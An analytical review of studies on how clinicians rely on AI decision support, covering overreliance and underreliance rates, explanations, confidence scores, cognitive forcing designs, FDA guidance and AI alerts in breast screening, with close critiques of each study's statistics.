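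With AICare, workload fell by almost the same amount for juniors (5.8 points) and seniors (6.0 points). Zhu and colleagues describe the reduction as "particularly pronounced" among juniors because it was statistically significant for them (p = 0.028) and not for seniors (p = 0.306). But a significant result and a non-significant one do not necessarily differ significantly from each other (Gelman, 2005), and these results give no evidence that AICare reduced workload more for one group than the other.

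Seniors and juniors differed more in their checking behaviour. Seniors hovered over the curve about three and a half times as often as juniors and switched between views about four times as often. Both differences were statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues infer that seniors practised "adversarial verification", testing the model's reasoning, while juniors used AICare as a "cognitive scaffold" to organise their own reasoning.

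Part of the difference between seniors and juniors may reflect time, since seniors spent about 1.8 times as long on each case with AICare. If the counts are averages per case, then per minute seniors hovered about twice as often as juniors and paged through the list only about a quarter more often. This comparison is imperfect because checking itself takes time. Longer lists also need more paging, and four of the nine seniors worked in Beijing, where the list contained 79 or 89 features, while all three juniors had a list of 40.

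The actions are ambiguous. Clinicians hover over the curve to read exact values, so a senior clinician who hovers often may be challenging the model or just struggling to read a cluttered chart. The chief physician the researchers cite as an example of careful scrutiny had also complained about the clutter.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a one-size-fits-all design is insufficient. Their obstetric participants give some support to changing the content for each specialty, such as by marking a timeline in weeks of pregnancy. The case for separate designs for junior and senior clinicians is weaker because everyone used the same version of AICare. A group that rates a screen lower might do better with a different design, or it might rate any design lower.

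### The worry about overreliance

Zhu and colleagues worry that juniors who accept AICare's output unchecked could gradually lose the ability to work without it. They cite earlier research on novices and interviews with four more obstetric staff. With AICare, the three recorded juniors checked less and worked faster, and their correct answers fell from 11 of 15 to 9 of 15. The five Xuzhou seniors improved from 14 of 25 to 20 of 25. These results could reflect overreliance by juniors and healthy scepticism by seniors, but they do not establish either.

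Neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.580 for juniors and 0.253 for seniors). The juniors' decline amounts to two answers. Each clinician also saw different patients on each display, and three people are too few to balance easy and difficult cases between the displays.

Some of the other ratings are evidence against this worry, which assumes that juniors find AICare easy to use. They gave it a below-average SUS score, lower than the seniors' score, and reported slightly less trust. Only the rise in confidence fits the worry better, at 0.69 for juniors and 0.22 for seniors. But four of the seven juniors worked in Beijing, where the researchers did not report accuracy, so nobody can tell whether their extra confidence was justified.

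Zhu and colleagues did not report answers separately for correct and incorrect predictions, so the accuracy figures cannot show overreliance directly. A rough calculation suggests that such a breakdown would have revealed little. If the model was wrong about two of the ten Xuzhou patients, each clinician would on average have seen one wrong prediction while using AICare, and the three juniors about three in total. The juniors gave six wrong answers, so at least three would have concerned patients for whom the model was right, which would be underreliance. The researchers' figures for the model are doubtful, so this is only an illustration, but the juniors' errors are not evidence that they followed AICare too readily.

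## How explanations and confidence displays change reliance on AI advice

### Two rates and a worked example

To tell whether AICare's junior clinicians relied on it too much, researchers would need two rates:

overreliance rate = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations

underreliance rate = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

Suppose an AI gives a yes-or-no recommendation for each of 100 patients and is correct for 80 of them. The table compares two invented screens that show clinicians the same recommendations in different ways.

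| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 76 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Underreliance rate | 5% | 15% |
| Overreliance rate | 60% | 20% |
| Agreement with the AI | 88% | 72% |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 84 |

Both designs leave 16 errors. With design A, clinicians make 12 of them by following the AI and 4 by overruling it. With design B, those two counts are swapped. If the AI's mistakes are mostly missed bleeds and the clinicians' own are mostly unnecessary scans, design B is much safer, but a study that reported only accuracy would not show the difference.

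The tie holds only because rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer always gives the right one. With three possible diagnoses, a clinician can reject the AI's wrong diagnosis and still choose a wrong one. If half of those rejections end in a wrong diagnosis, design A gives 80 correct decisions and design B 76. For yes-or-no answers at the same two rates, design A gives about 92 correct decisions and design B 85 when the model is right 95 times in 100, but 73 and 83 when it is right 60 times. A hospital therefore needs to know how accurate the model is on its own patients before it can choose between the designs.

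These rates also count a clinician as following the AI when the two agreed from the start. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people who accept everything an accurate system suggests will perform well, but they are merely complying.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) separates the influence of AI advice from mere agreement with it in a study of 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answers of CORA, a language model that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions and that the physicians ended up wrong in 61 of those. Counting all 61 as overreliance gives an upper limit of 66%, but in 44 of them the physician had been wrong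 before seeing CORA's answer. In the other 48 of the 92 decisions, the physician was right at first, and 17 of those answers (35%) were changed to a wrong one.

### What an explanation can do

An explanation helps when it shows that a prediction is based on a bad reason. For example, a nephrologist who sees that a patient's predicted high risk of death is based mainly on one albumin value, and who knows that the laboratory mixed up the sample, can discard the prediction. This works only if the clinician reads the explanation, understands it and knows something that the model does not take into account.

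Explanations can also do harm. Reading one takes attention that the clinician could have spent on the patient's data. Its mere presence may also reassure the clinician, since a fluent paragraph looks carefully reasoned even when its conclusion is wrong. A system that explains every recommendation also explains the wrong ones. If explanations are equally persuasive for right and wrong advice, clinicians will follow more of both, which moves them from design B towards design A. Both error rates can fall only if the explanations for right and wrong advice differ in a way that the clinician notices.

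### Apartment prices and visible formulas

The best-known test of whether explanations overload people comes from outside medicine. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 lay people, recruited online, estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The model used either two of the facts or all eight, and some people also saw its formula (such as $350,000 for each bathroom).

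The researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms that the formula priced far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who could not (p = 0.003). The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. The number of features in the model had no strong effect on whether people caught the mistake, so these experiments are better evidence about showing a model's workings than about showing many features. People who saw the most information, a visible formula with eight terms, gave the worst estimates for ordinary apartments, but this result came from an unplanned analysis.

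In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the harm from the visible formula disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had kept people from noticing the odd apartment, and that people who gave their own estimate first had already noticed it. They tested this in the fourth experiment by using a red message on some screens to point out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The visible formula again made people follow the bad prediction more closely when there was no message, but the difference was no longer significant when the message appeared.

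That fits with overload, but the researchers did not measure attention or workload. People may instead have followed the formula because they understood it and found it reasonable. The message would have helped then too, because it also gave them a hint that the prediction might be wrong. The lesson for clinical screens is similar either way: a short warning about the particular case did more to help people catch the error than a full view of how the model works.

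### Citations and written explanations

Citations should be especially useful as explanations because physicians can check the answer against them. When physicians saw CORA's answers and sources, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Chanda and colleagues also asked the physicians to judge whether each source supported CORA's answer, whether or not they thought the answer was correct. The table shows what physicians did when CORA disagreed with them.

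| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians followed CORA selectively, depending on whether its sources seemed to support its advice. When the sources seemed irrelevant, the physicians kept a correct answer against wrong advice 92% of the time, but they also rejected two-thirds of the correct advice. When a source seemed to support wrong advice, they kept a correct answer in 8 of 23 cases (35%, 95% interval 17% to 53%). That group is small, but the difference between 35% and 92% is too large to be due to chance.

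It is less certain that the citations caused the switch. Nobody assigned physicians to convincing or unconvincing sources, and physicians who already doubted their answers may have been more likely both to see support in a source and to change their minds. Also, no group saw CORA's answers without sources, so the overall gain may have come from the answers alone.

The favourable average also hides considerable underreliance. According to the published counts, CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so physicians who accepted every answer would have done better than the 82.6% they achieved. Rejecting right advice lowered the physicians' accuracy more than rejecting wrong advice raised it. These results do not justify accepting every answer in a clinic, where questions do not come from examination-style question sets.

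Written explanations without sources have had mixed effects. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of skin diagnosis published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, with Xuhai Xu as lead author. DHInsights reports that lay people who received correct AI advice with a written explanation improved their accuracy by 13.4%. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanation and by 14.6% without it. Clinicians resisted wrong advice better and did best with the prediction alone, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

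*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a pattern similar to designs A and B with abstract visual puzzles, but the differences between the displays were not statistically significant (p = 0.210 for agreement and 0.055 for recovery). People who read an explanation agreed with 84.2% of the correct AI answers and recovered from 16.2% of the wrong ones. With a plain probability instead, they agreed with 75.8% and recovered from 37.5%.

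### Confidence scores in breast ultrasound

A confidence score is much shorter than an explanation. It gives the probability the model assigns to its own answer, to help clinicians judge when to be careful. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) tested such scores with 28 American health professionals, about 60% of them radiologists. The participants classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, ten images at a time. They worked first without AI, then with suggestions alone from a model that was 81% accurate, then with probabilities, then with the tumour's suspected location marked as well, and finally with areas of high and low confidence marked.

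Compared with showing no confidence score, showing a score of 90% or more raised trust by 0.10 points on a five-point scale, which was not significant (p = 0.169). This result does not support the abstract's claim that high scores "substantially increased trust". The abstract also reports that high scores led to overreliance. Lower scores reduced trust by 0.16 points (p = 0.023) and agreement by 0.19 (p = 0.005). Diagnosis times were also longer with lower scores, by about half the baseline (0.131 on 0.260; the paper gives no unit).

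The evidence for overreliance is a 1.5-percentage-point drop in accuracy with high scores (p = 0.020). For low scores, the paper reports a larger drop of 8.7 points but calls it non-significant (p = 0.675). These figures can hardly both be right, because they imply that the estimate for low scores was about 30 times less precise than the one for high scores, whereas the two were about equally precise for trust, agreement and time. Swapping the two p-values makes the precision match for accuracy too, so either the p-values or the drops are probably in the wrong rows. If the p-values are misplaced, high scores had no detectable effect on accuracy; if the drops are, high scores were associated with a loss of 8.7 points rather than 1.5.

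Even a correct table could not settle the question, because Rezaeian and colleagues did not report how often participants followed wrong advice. They also did not assign the scores at random. The model gives low scores to images that are hard for it, and a blurred image might slow a radiologist down with or without a score next to it. Every participant completed the conditions in the same order, so practice and tiredness could also have affected the comparison.

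Participants' ratings of mental demand hardly changed when the AI gave additional information, but their stress rose by 0.39 points when the tumour's location first appeared (p = 0.015).

### Overall accuracy or accuracy on similar cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by Ning Wang and four co-authors, argues that telling physicians how often a model is right overall does not help them, and that they should see how it performed on similar past cases. The evidence is an experiment that tested five ways of presenting the AI's performance. Its 272 participants did not have to be clinicians. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) evidently describes the same experiment in full. In it, American adults from an online panel guessed whether a Californian earned more than $80,000 a year.

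Each person made 40 guesses. One group worked alone, and the other four saw recommendations from a model that was right 32 times out of 40.

| What the group saw | Mean share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Recommendation only | 79.0% |
| Recommendation, and that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Recommendation with a confidence score | 82.5% |
| Recommendation with the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

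Only the last two groups did significantly better than the people who worked alone. By that comparison, showing accuracy on similar cases helped, but ordinary confidence scores did at least as well. People shown accuracy on similar cases scored 2.5 points higher than those shown only the recommendation, but with about 54 people in each group, the 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly −1 to 6. The experiment does not show that accuracy on similar cases is better than confidence scores, or even clearly better than no performance information.

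The 2026 abstract adds that information about similar cases was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident", but the earlier paper reports a different result. Behzad and colleagues had chosen the model's eight errors so that confidence scores were suitably low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. Compared with the recommendation-only group, both groups with case-by-case information followed the low-confidence errors less often and the high-confidence errors more often. The group with similar cases followed high-confidence errors slightly less often than the group with confidence scores, but the difference was not significant.

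Confidence scores are useful only to the extent that they track the model's mistakes. If most of a hospital model's errors came with high scores, showing the scores would increase overreliance. The participants also learned after every guess whether they had been right, which gave them 50 chances (including ten for practice) to learn how reliable the scores were. A doctor who estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year may wait months for that feedback.

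Another option is selective prediction, which withholds a recommendation when the model is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned clinicians to ordinary AI or to this version. Some clinicians may take a missing recommendation to mean that nothing is wrong.

### Annotated brain scans and dental X-rays

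Researchers can study overreliance most directly by deliberately showing clinicians wrong advice. In an earlier American study, 572 clinicians assessed written cases of acute respiratory failure, some with help from an AI model. Biased advice made their diagnoses less accurate, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

A randomised crossover trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* collected a larger set of readings. Yesil (2026) summarises it in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*. Fifty radiologists and 75 novices looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans without AI, with a plain AI prediction, and with a prediction plus markings on the scan. The AI advice was wrong in 20% of cases. The novices were non-radiologist physicians and medical trainees, and the participants came from ten countries, according to *Underreliance Harms Human-AI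 Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, apparently an earlier version of the trial paper.

When the annotated advice was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). Because the baseline was no AI, this does not measure how much the annotations added to a plain prediction. Participants rated annotated advice as slightly more useful than plain advice. They spent about 1.8 seconds less per scan with annotated advice than when working alone, but the interval for that difference includes zero.

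In the trial, underreliance reduced accuracy more than overreliance did. This may be partly because the AI was right on about 40 of the 50 scans, so readers had more chances to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice. A reader who rejected a fifth of the right advice and followed a fifth of the wrong advice would make 8 errors of underreliance and 2 of overreliance. The finding matters for a hospital whose model is right four times in five, but it does not mean that clinicians are more inclined to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

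Visual prompts were less successful in dentistry. *AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil, 2026), published in *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*, reports a trial in which 60 dental faculty members and 62 students looked for bone loss around the roots of teeth on X-rays. Accuracy was 87.8% without AI, 84.0% with visual markings and 84.4% with written recommendations. The differences were not significant, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced accuracy, and it gives no sign that either display helped.

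The misled dentists were students, and those who saw the markings agreed significantly more with wrong advice only on particular difficult cases, such as one molar. A trial with many teeth and several groups can produce a few such results by chance. Faculty members who saw the markings reported less confidence afterwards than students did, but a confidence rating cannot show whether this was healthy doubt or needless worry.

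Other imaging studies disagree on who is at risk. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), a study of eye disease, trainees changed 75.4% of their first answers when the AI's answer differed, compared with 42.6% for experts. Trainees' first answers are more often wrong, so many of those changes may have been appropriate. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, on early tooth decay, reports potential benefits for novices and potential risks for experts.

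### Advice that clinicians discount or never open

Clinicians may also discount advice because it comes from an AI. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the chance of infection before and after seeing a further result, which the researchers randomly labelled as an AI prediction or a dipstick test. The two were equally accurate, but the physicians changed their estimates 41% less when the result was labelled as an AI prediction, and about a third largely ignored the AI prediction.

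Physicians who did use the AI made a different mistake. When they also saw a second result that added nothing new, they treated the two as separate pieces of evidence. A dashboard can lead to the same error whenever it shows a laboratory value next to a prediction based on that value. A doctor who worries about a low albumin, and then worries more because of a high risk score that mostly reflects the albumin, has counted it twice. A feature attribution could help by showing that the score depends largely on the albumin.

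These experiments showed clinicians the advice directly, but in practice someone often has to open it. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), in *Nature Medicine*, evaluated a system called SHAKED for four weeks in one of two parallel emergency department units, with 1,138 patients across both. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30%, according to Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

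The odds that a physician opened SHAKED fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift (odds ratio 0.72, 95% interval 0.62 to 0.83). A physician with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 21% chance four hours later. Use also fell over the month, which Yesil attributes to tiredness during shifts. But every week has early and late hours, so tiredness late in a shift cannot explain why use was lower in the fourth week than in the first unless the shifts became longer or harder. The novelty may have worn off, or physicians may have decided that the system seldom told them anything new.

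The reported figures show when physicians opened SHAKED but not what they did with the advice they read, so they do not measure reliance. Physicians used the tool more selectively than the overall decline suggests, since the odds of use were about three times as high when they needed a radiology consultation. Skipping the AI for a sprained ankle and opening it for a puzzling scan may be sensible. The hourly decline is still a warning to designers that a screen tested on rested volunteers may get little attention at the end of a shift.

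### The FDA's independent-review criterion

American law gives developers a reason to display more explanation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on it. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a program that reads brain scans is a device no matter how much explanation it displays.

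The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it applies this condition in guidance on decision support software that it revised in January 2026. It looks for a statement of the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients; the medical information that goes into a recommendation; a plain-language account of how the software reaches it; and a description of the data and studies behind the method. Clinicians should also see anything relevant to the particular patient, such as missing or unexpected values.

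This is a lot of additional text for a dashboard that already shows 40 or 89 features. Developers can put the purpose and the supporting studies in the software's labelling, since these are the same for every patient. The inputs and the reasons for a particular prediction change with each case, so they have to be available when the clinician makes the decision.

A developer can meet the criterion by enabling clinicians to check a recommendation, without any evidence that they do check it or that checking helps them. CORA's physicians saw and rated every source, yet often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. General disclaimers help even less. Zhu and colleagues labelled AICare's outputs "preliminary clinical interpretations" that need human verification, but this label applies equally to every prediction, so clinicians can't use it to identify which ones to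 doubt.

Missing and unexpected values are the most promising item on the FDA's list. A line such as "no potassium result since March" takes up little room, applies to one patient and gives the clinician a specific reason to doubt the prediction. It closely resembles the message about bedrooms and bathrooms that helped people notice the overpriced apartment, but no one has yet tried that message on clinicians.

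## Interfaces that slow the user down on purpose

A clinician can ignore a warning about a missing potassium result, but some designs require an extra step before the user can see the AI's advice or act on it. Designers call these steps cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision and make the user reason.

The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" (pauses to reconsider a diagnosis) serve the same purpose without AI. Results were mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a checklist that improved medical students' diagnoses in written cases, and a study by Sherbino in which training in forcing strategies did not reduce students' errors.

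### How the added steps work

Suppose a nephrologist is estimating a dialysis patient's risk of dying within a year, and the dashboard already shows the model's estimate of 15%. The doctor may start from 15% and adjust too little, even if the albumin trend looks much worse. Psychologists call this anchoring, and 88% of the 41 medical residents in a survey cited in *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) had encountered it. A designer can counter it by hiding the model's estimate until the doctor has entered one. If the doctor enters 40%, the gap between the two estimates is a reason to review the case again.

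Showing advice only on request is meant to reduce underreliance, since people sometimes resist unsolicited advice that contradicts them. Someone who asks for an explanation may also be more willing to read it. But a doctor can request the advice immediately and still be anchored by it, or never request it, as often happened with the emergency department system SHAKED.

A delay hides the AI's advice for a fixed time to keep users from accepting it without thinking. In theory, users form a hypothesis while they wait and then check the advice against it, but they can also just wait. *Who Thinks First?* therefore compares a timed delay with a design that unlocks the AI only after the user has visibly worked on the task.

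Designers can also require users to justify accepting the AI's advice, which guards against overreliance, or overriding it, which guards against underreliance but makes accepting the advice the easier option. The question has to come early enough to affect the decision. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), where one design asked users for feedback, a participant said, "I had already made my mind up by the third phase".

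A gentler version leaves part of the AI's explanation for the user to work out. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced overreliance in two studies, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and another in which 210 people corrected short texts.

### The experiment with meals

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied forcing functions, a technique used in medicine, to AI advice. They recruited 260 people online and analysed data from 199 of them. Participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. In a quarter of the meals, the AI missed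 the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

Two designs showed the explanation immediately, and one of them also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three others added friction by making users click for the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer before seeing it. Some participants also worked without AI. The first three rows of the table are about choosing the ingredient to remove.

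| | No AI | Simple explanation | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "The system was complex" (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 26 inferred from the published statistics. For the full decision, which included choosing the new ingredient, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant difference. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show which is best. People without AI did much better on these meals than either group that saw the wrong advice.

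Accuracy across all meals was almost the same with forcing as with simple explanations. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 67% of the time with forcing and about 72% with simple explanations. Forcing apparently helped people resist wrong advice, but also led them to reject or overlook right advice, which offset the gain.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, though the direct comparisons support this only in part. Users rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than simple explanations, but their trust in the system and their wish to use it did not differ significantly between the two. The broader conclusion rests on correlations showing that people who liked and trusted the system less did better when it was wrong, but sceptical people might resist wrong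 advice under any design.

The researchers also measured "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among people above the median, forcing cut overreliance from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not a significant drop. The 20-point and 13-point drops are too close to establish a real difference between the groups in samples of this size. Forcing significantly reduced trust in the system and the wish to use it only among people above the median.

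### A clinical test with heart sounds

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the answer-first design in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* and did not find the same benefit. In their study, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before listening. The others gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's.

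Participants heard the same ten recordings in each of four blocks, while the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The researchers had told them it was 96% accurate in validation. Overall, participants who saw the AI's answer first did about as well as those who had to answer first. In the last block, those who saw the AI's answer first were correct 65% of the time, compared with 52% for those who answered first. Only two answers were possible and the AI was always wrong in that block, so every error meant agreeing with it. Overreliance was thus 35% and 48% respectively, although the researchers had predicted that answering first would reduce it.

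The 12.5-point difference in the last block has a 95% interval of about −2 to 27, so answering first may not have done any harm. But any benefit was probably no more than about 2 points.

Having participants answer first did not work. Their unassisted accuracy stayed about the same throughout, but in the last three blocks their final answers were less accurate than their first ones. Their confidence in their first answers also fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants questioned their own judgement instead of the AI's. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

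Users in the meal experiment could check the AI's explanation against the photograph, whereas the heart-sound AI gave only the word "normal" or "abnormal". This difference may matter because a doctor who disagrees with a one-word answer has no explanation to examine. The last block of the heart-sound experiment was artificial, because the researchers deliberately mismatched the sound and its visual trace, and few real systems are wrong every time.

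An independent first judgement may have other benefits. Schlicker and colleagues think it could help doctors keep their diagnostic skills. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read descriptions of consultations were averse to diagnostic AI unless the physician had assessed the patient before looking at its output.

### The effect on usability scores

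Two of the statements rated in the meal experiment closely match the first two items of the System Usability Scale (SUS). With forcing, the rating for frequent use was 0.16 points lower and the rating for complexity was 0.31 points higher. Each point on an item counts for 2.5 SUS points, so these two changes would lower a score by about 1.2. If all ten items worsened by the average of the two, the score would fall by about 6.

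A drop of that size can reverse a ranking. Suppose a hospital tests the two invented screens from the discussion of reliance. Clinicians follow 60% of wrong recommendations with design A and 20% with design B, but design A scores 72 on the SUS and design B scores 68. A hospital that ranks them by SUS alone would buy design A, even if following wrong advice is the more dangerous error. The SUS item on confidence could widen design A's lead.

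A low score doesn't show that an interface is safe either. The extra step in the heart-sound experiment added work without measurable improvement, so users would have had good reason to rate it poorly. To tell useful friction from useless, a hospital would have to include wrong advice in its tests and count how often clinicians follow it, alongside the questionnaire.

Friction does not always make a task feel harder. In the meal experiment, participants rated the task almost equally difficult with and without forcing (2.84 and 2.86 out of 5).

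### Bypassing, habit and urgent care

A clinician who must enter an estimate before seeing the AI's can type 50% for every patient, in which case the step takes time without protecting anyone. Neither experiment could show how soon this might happen, because participants judged 12 scored meals with each design in one and 40 heart sounds in total in the other, far fewer cases than a clinician would see in months of daily use. *Who Does What?* cites research linking forcing functions to alert fatigue among physicians, but there is little direct evidence that clinicians come to perform these steps automatically.

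In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, a researcher named Riva expects professionals to be more willing to accept friction in high-stakes work than users of consumer products, who typically abandon systems that demand thought. But willing professionals may still lack the time, as the ophthalmologist's remark in the title of *If I Had All the Time in the World* implies.

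In urgent care, a delay can cause harm. Xu and colleagues would make friction mandatory for high-stakes judgements but prohibit staged debate between AI systems where time is extremely short and people have no capacity to override. A trauma team makes high-stakes judgements in very little time, so the two rules are in tension there. A 30-second wait might be reasonable before a doctor signs a routine scan report and dangerous while a patient is bleeding.

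### A time budget

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) attributes anchoring partly to a shortage of time and tests a strategy for allocating time to decisions. The same reasoning applies to a clinic's day. Suppose a clinician sees 40 cases a day, the AI is wrong in four of them, and the extra step takes 20 seconds. Suppose also that forcing changes accuracy as it apparently did in the meal experiment, adding 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and subtracting 5 when it is right.

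| | Every case | Six cases, including two of the model's errors | Six cases chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time per day | 13 min 20 s | 2 min | 2 min |
| Model errors covered per day | 4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Correct decisions gained in 100 days | 76 | 38 | 11 |
| Correct decisions lost in 100 days | 180 | 20 | 27 |

On these assumptions, adding the step to every case takes more than 13 minutes a day and makes decisions worse overall, because the model is usually right and the step leads users to reject some correct advice. The step improves accuracy only when the model is wrong in more than about 21% of cases (5 ÷ 24). The 5-point loss was estimated from lay people choosing food, so these figures illustrate the calculation and do not predict clinical results. They also count all errors equally. If following a wrong "low risk" prediction could kill a patient and rejecting a correct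 one would only lead to another blood test, friction could be worthwhile at a much lower error rate.

### What selective friction needs from the model

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) uses the term "selective friction" for a design that always shows the user the prediction and adds a yellow flag when the model is uncertain. It assumes that the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated. In a calibrated model, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right. Without calibration, a designer who flags predictions below 80% confidence does not know how often those predictions are wrong.

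To identify which cases need a second look, a model's confidence estimates must be calibrated and also tend to be lower for wrong predictions than for right ones. A model that is right for 90% of patients and reports 90% confidence for every one of them is perfectly calibrated, but flags based on its confidence are no better than the random choice in the table. A hospital has to check both properties on its own patients, and again when the patients, the equipment or the model changes.

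Even with useful estimates, two of the four daily errors in the example carry no flag, and clinicians may take the absence of a flag as reassurance. Designers can partly compensate by also adding the step to decisions where a mistake would be dangerous, such as stopping a treatment, however confident the model is.

### Selective prompts in breast screening

In routine breast screening in Germany, the trigger has instead been disagreement between the radiologist and the AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 260,739 women whose scans were read by at least one radiologist using an AI-supported viewer. The radiologist first read the scan without seeing whether the AI had found it highly suspicious. If the radiologist called a scan normal that the AI had found highly suspicious,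 an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion.

The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations (0.9%). Radiologists accepted it in 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 11 alerts. The acceptance rate of nearly one half suggests that they were not accepting or dismissing alerts by reflex. The median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations that set off the alert and 30 seconds for those the AI left unclassified. The extra time averages roughly one second per woman screened.

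Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with no increase in the share of women called back for more tests. This difference cannot be attributed to the alert alone, because the viewer also labelled scans that looked clearly normal, and a second radiologist might have found some of the 204 cancers anyway. Eisemann and colleagues did not assign scans at random, and their team included staff of the company that makes the software. Radiologists could also avoid the alert by using their ordinary viewer, and some switched viewers depending on the AI's label. The researchers adjusted for this statistically.

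The alert guarded against missed cancers when the AI rated a scan suspicious and the radiologist did not. The system had no equivalent safeguard against radiologists agreeing too readily with a "normal" label, which appeared in the worklist before they began reading. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with that label, and 20 of the women whose scans were labeled normal turned out to have cancer.

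## Why one design may not suit every user group

The alert in German breast screening serves radiologists doing a single task. A hospital dashboard usually has more varied users, including students, nurses and consultants, so its designers have to decide whether each group needs its own version.

Groups that perform differently do not necessarily need different designs. Suppose students find 60% of the important results on screen A and 70% on screen B, while consultants find 80% on A and 90% on B. Consultants do better on both screens, but B is the better screen for both groups. If consultants instead found 90% on A and 80% on B, the hospital would have a reason to offer both. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of a design depends on who is using it. Much of the research cited in favour of tailored screens shows only that some groups do worse than others.

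### How users differ

The examples in the table are illustrations, and a single user can differ from another in several of these ways at once.

| Difference | Information needed | Effort of reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | A student may need normal ranges and a suggested interpretation | A specialist recognises a familiar pattern in several values |
| Role | A nurse may need to know which test is due, a doctor whether to change the treatment | Each has to search past items meant for the other |
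| Specialty | An obstetrician thinks in weeks of pregnancy, a nephrologist in months of dialysis | Abbreviations and ranges from another specialty take longer to decode |
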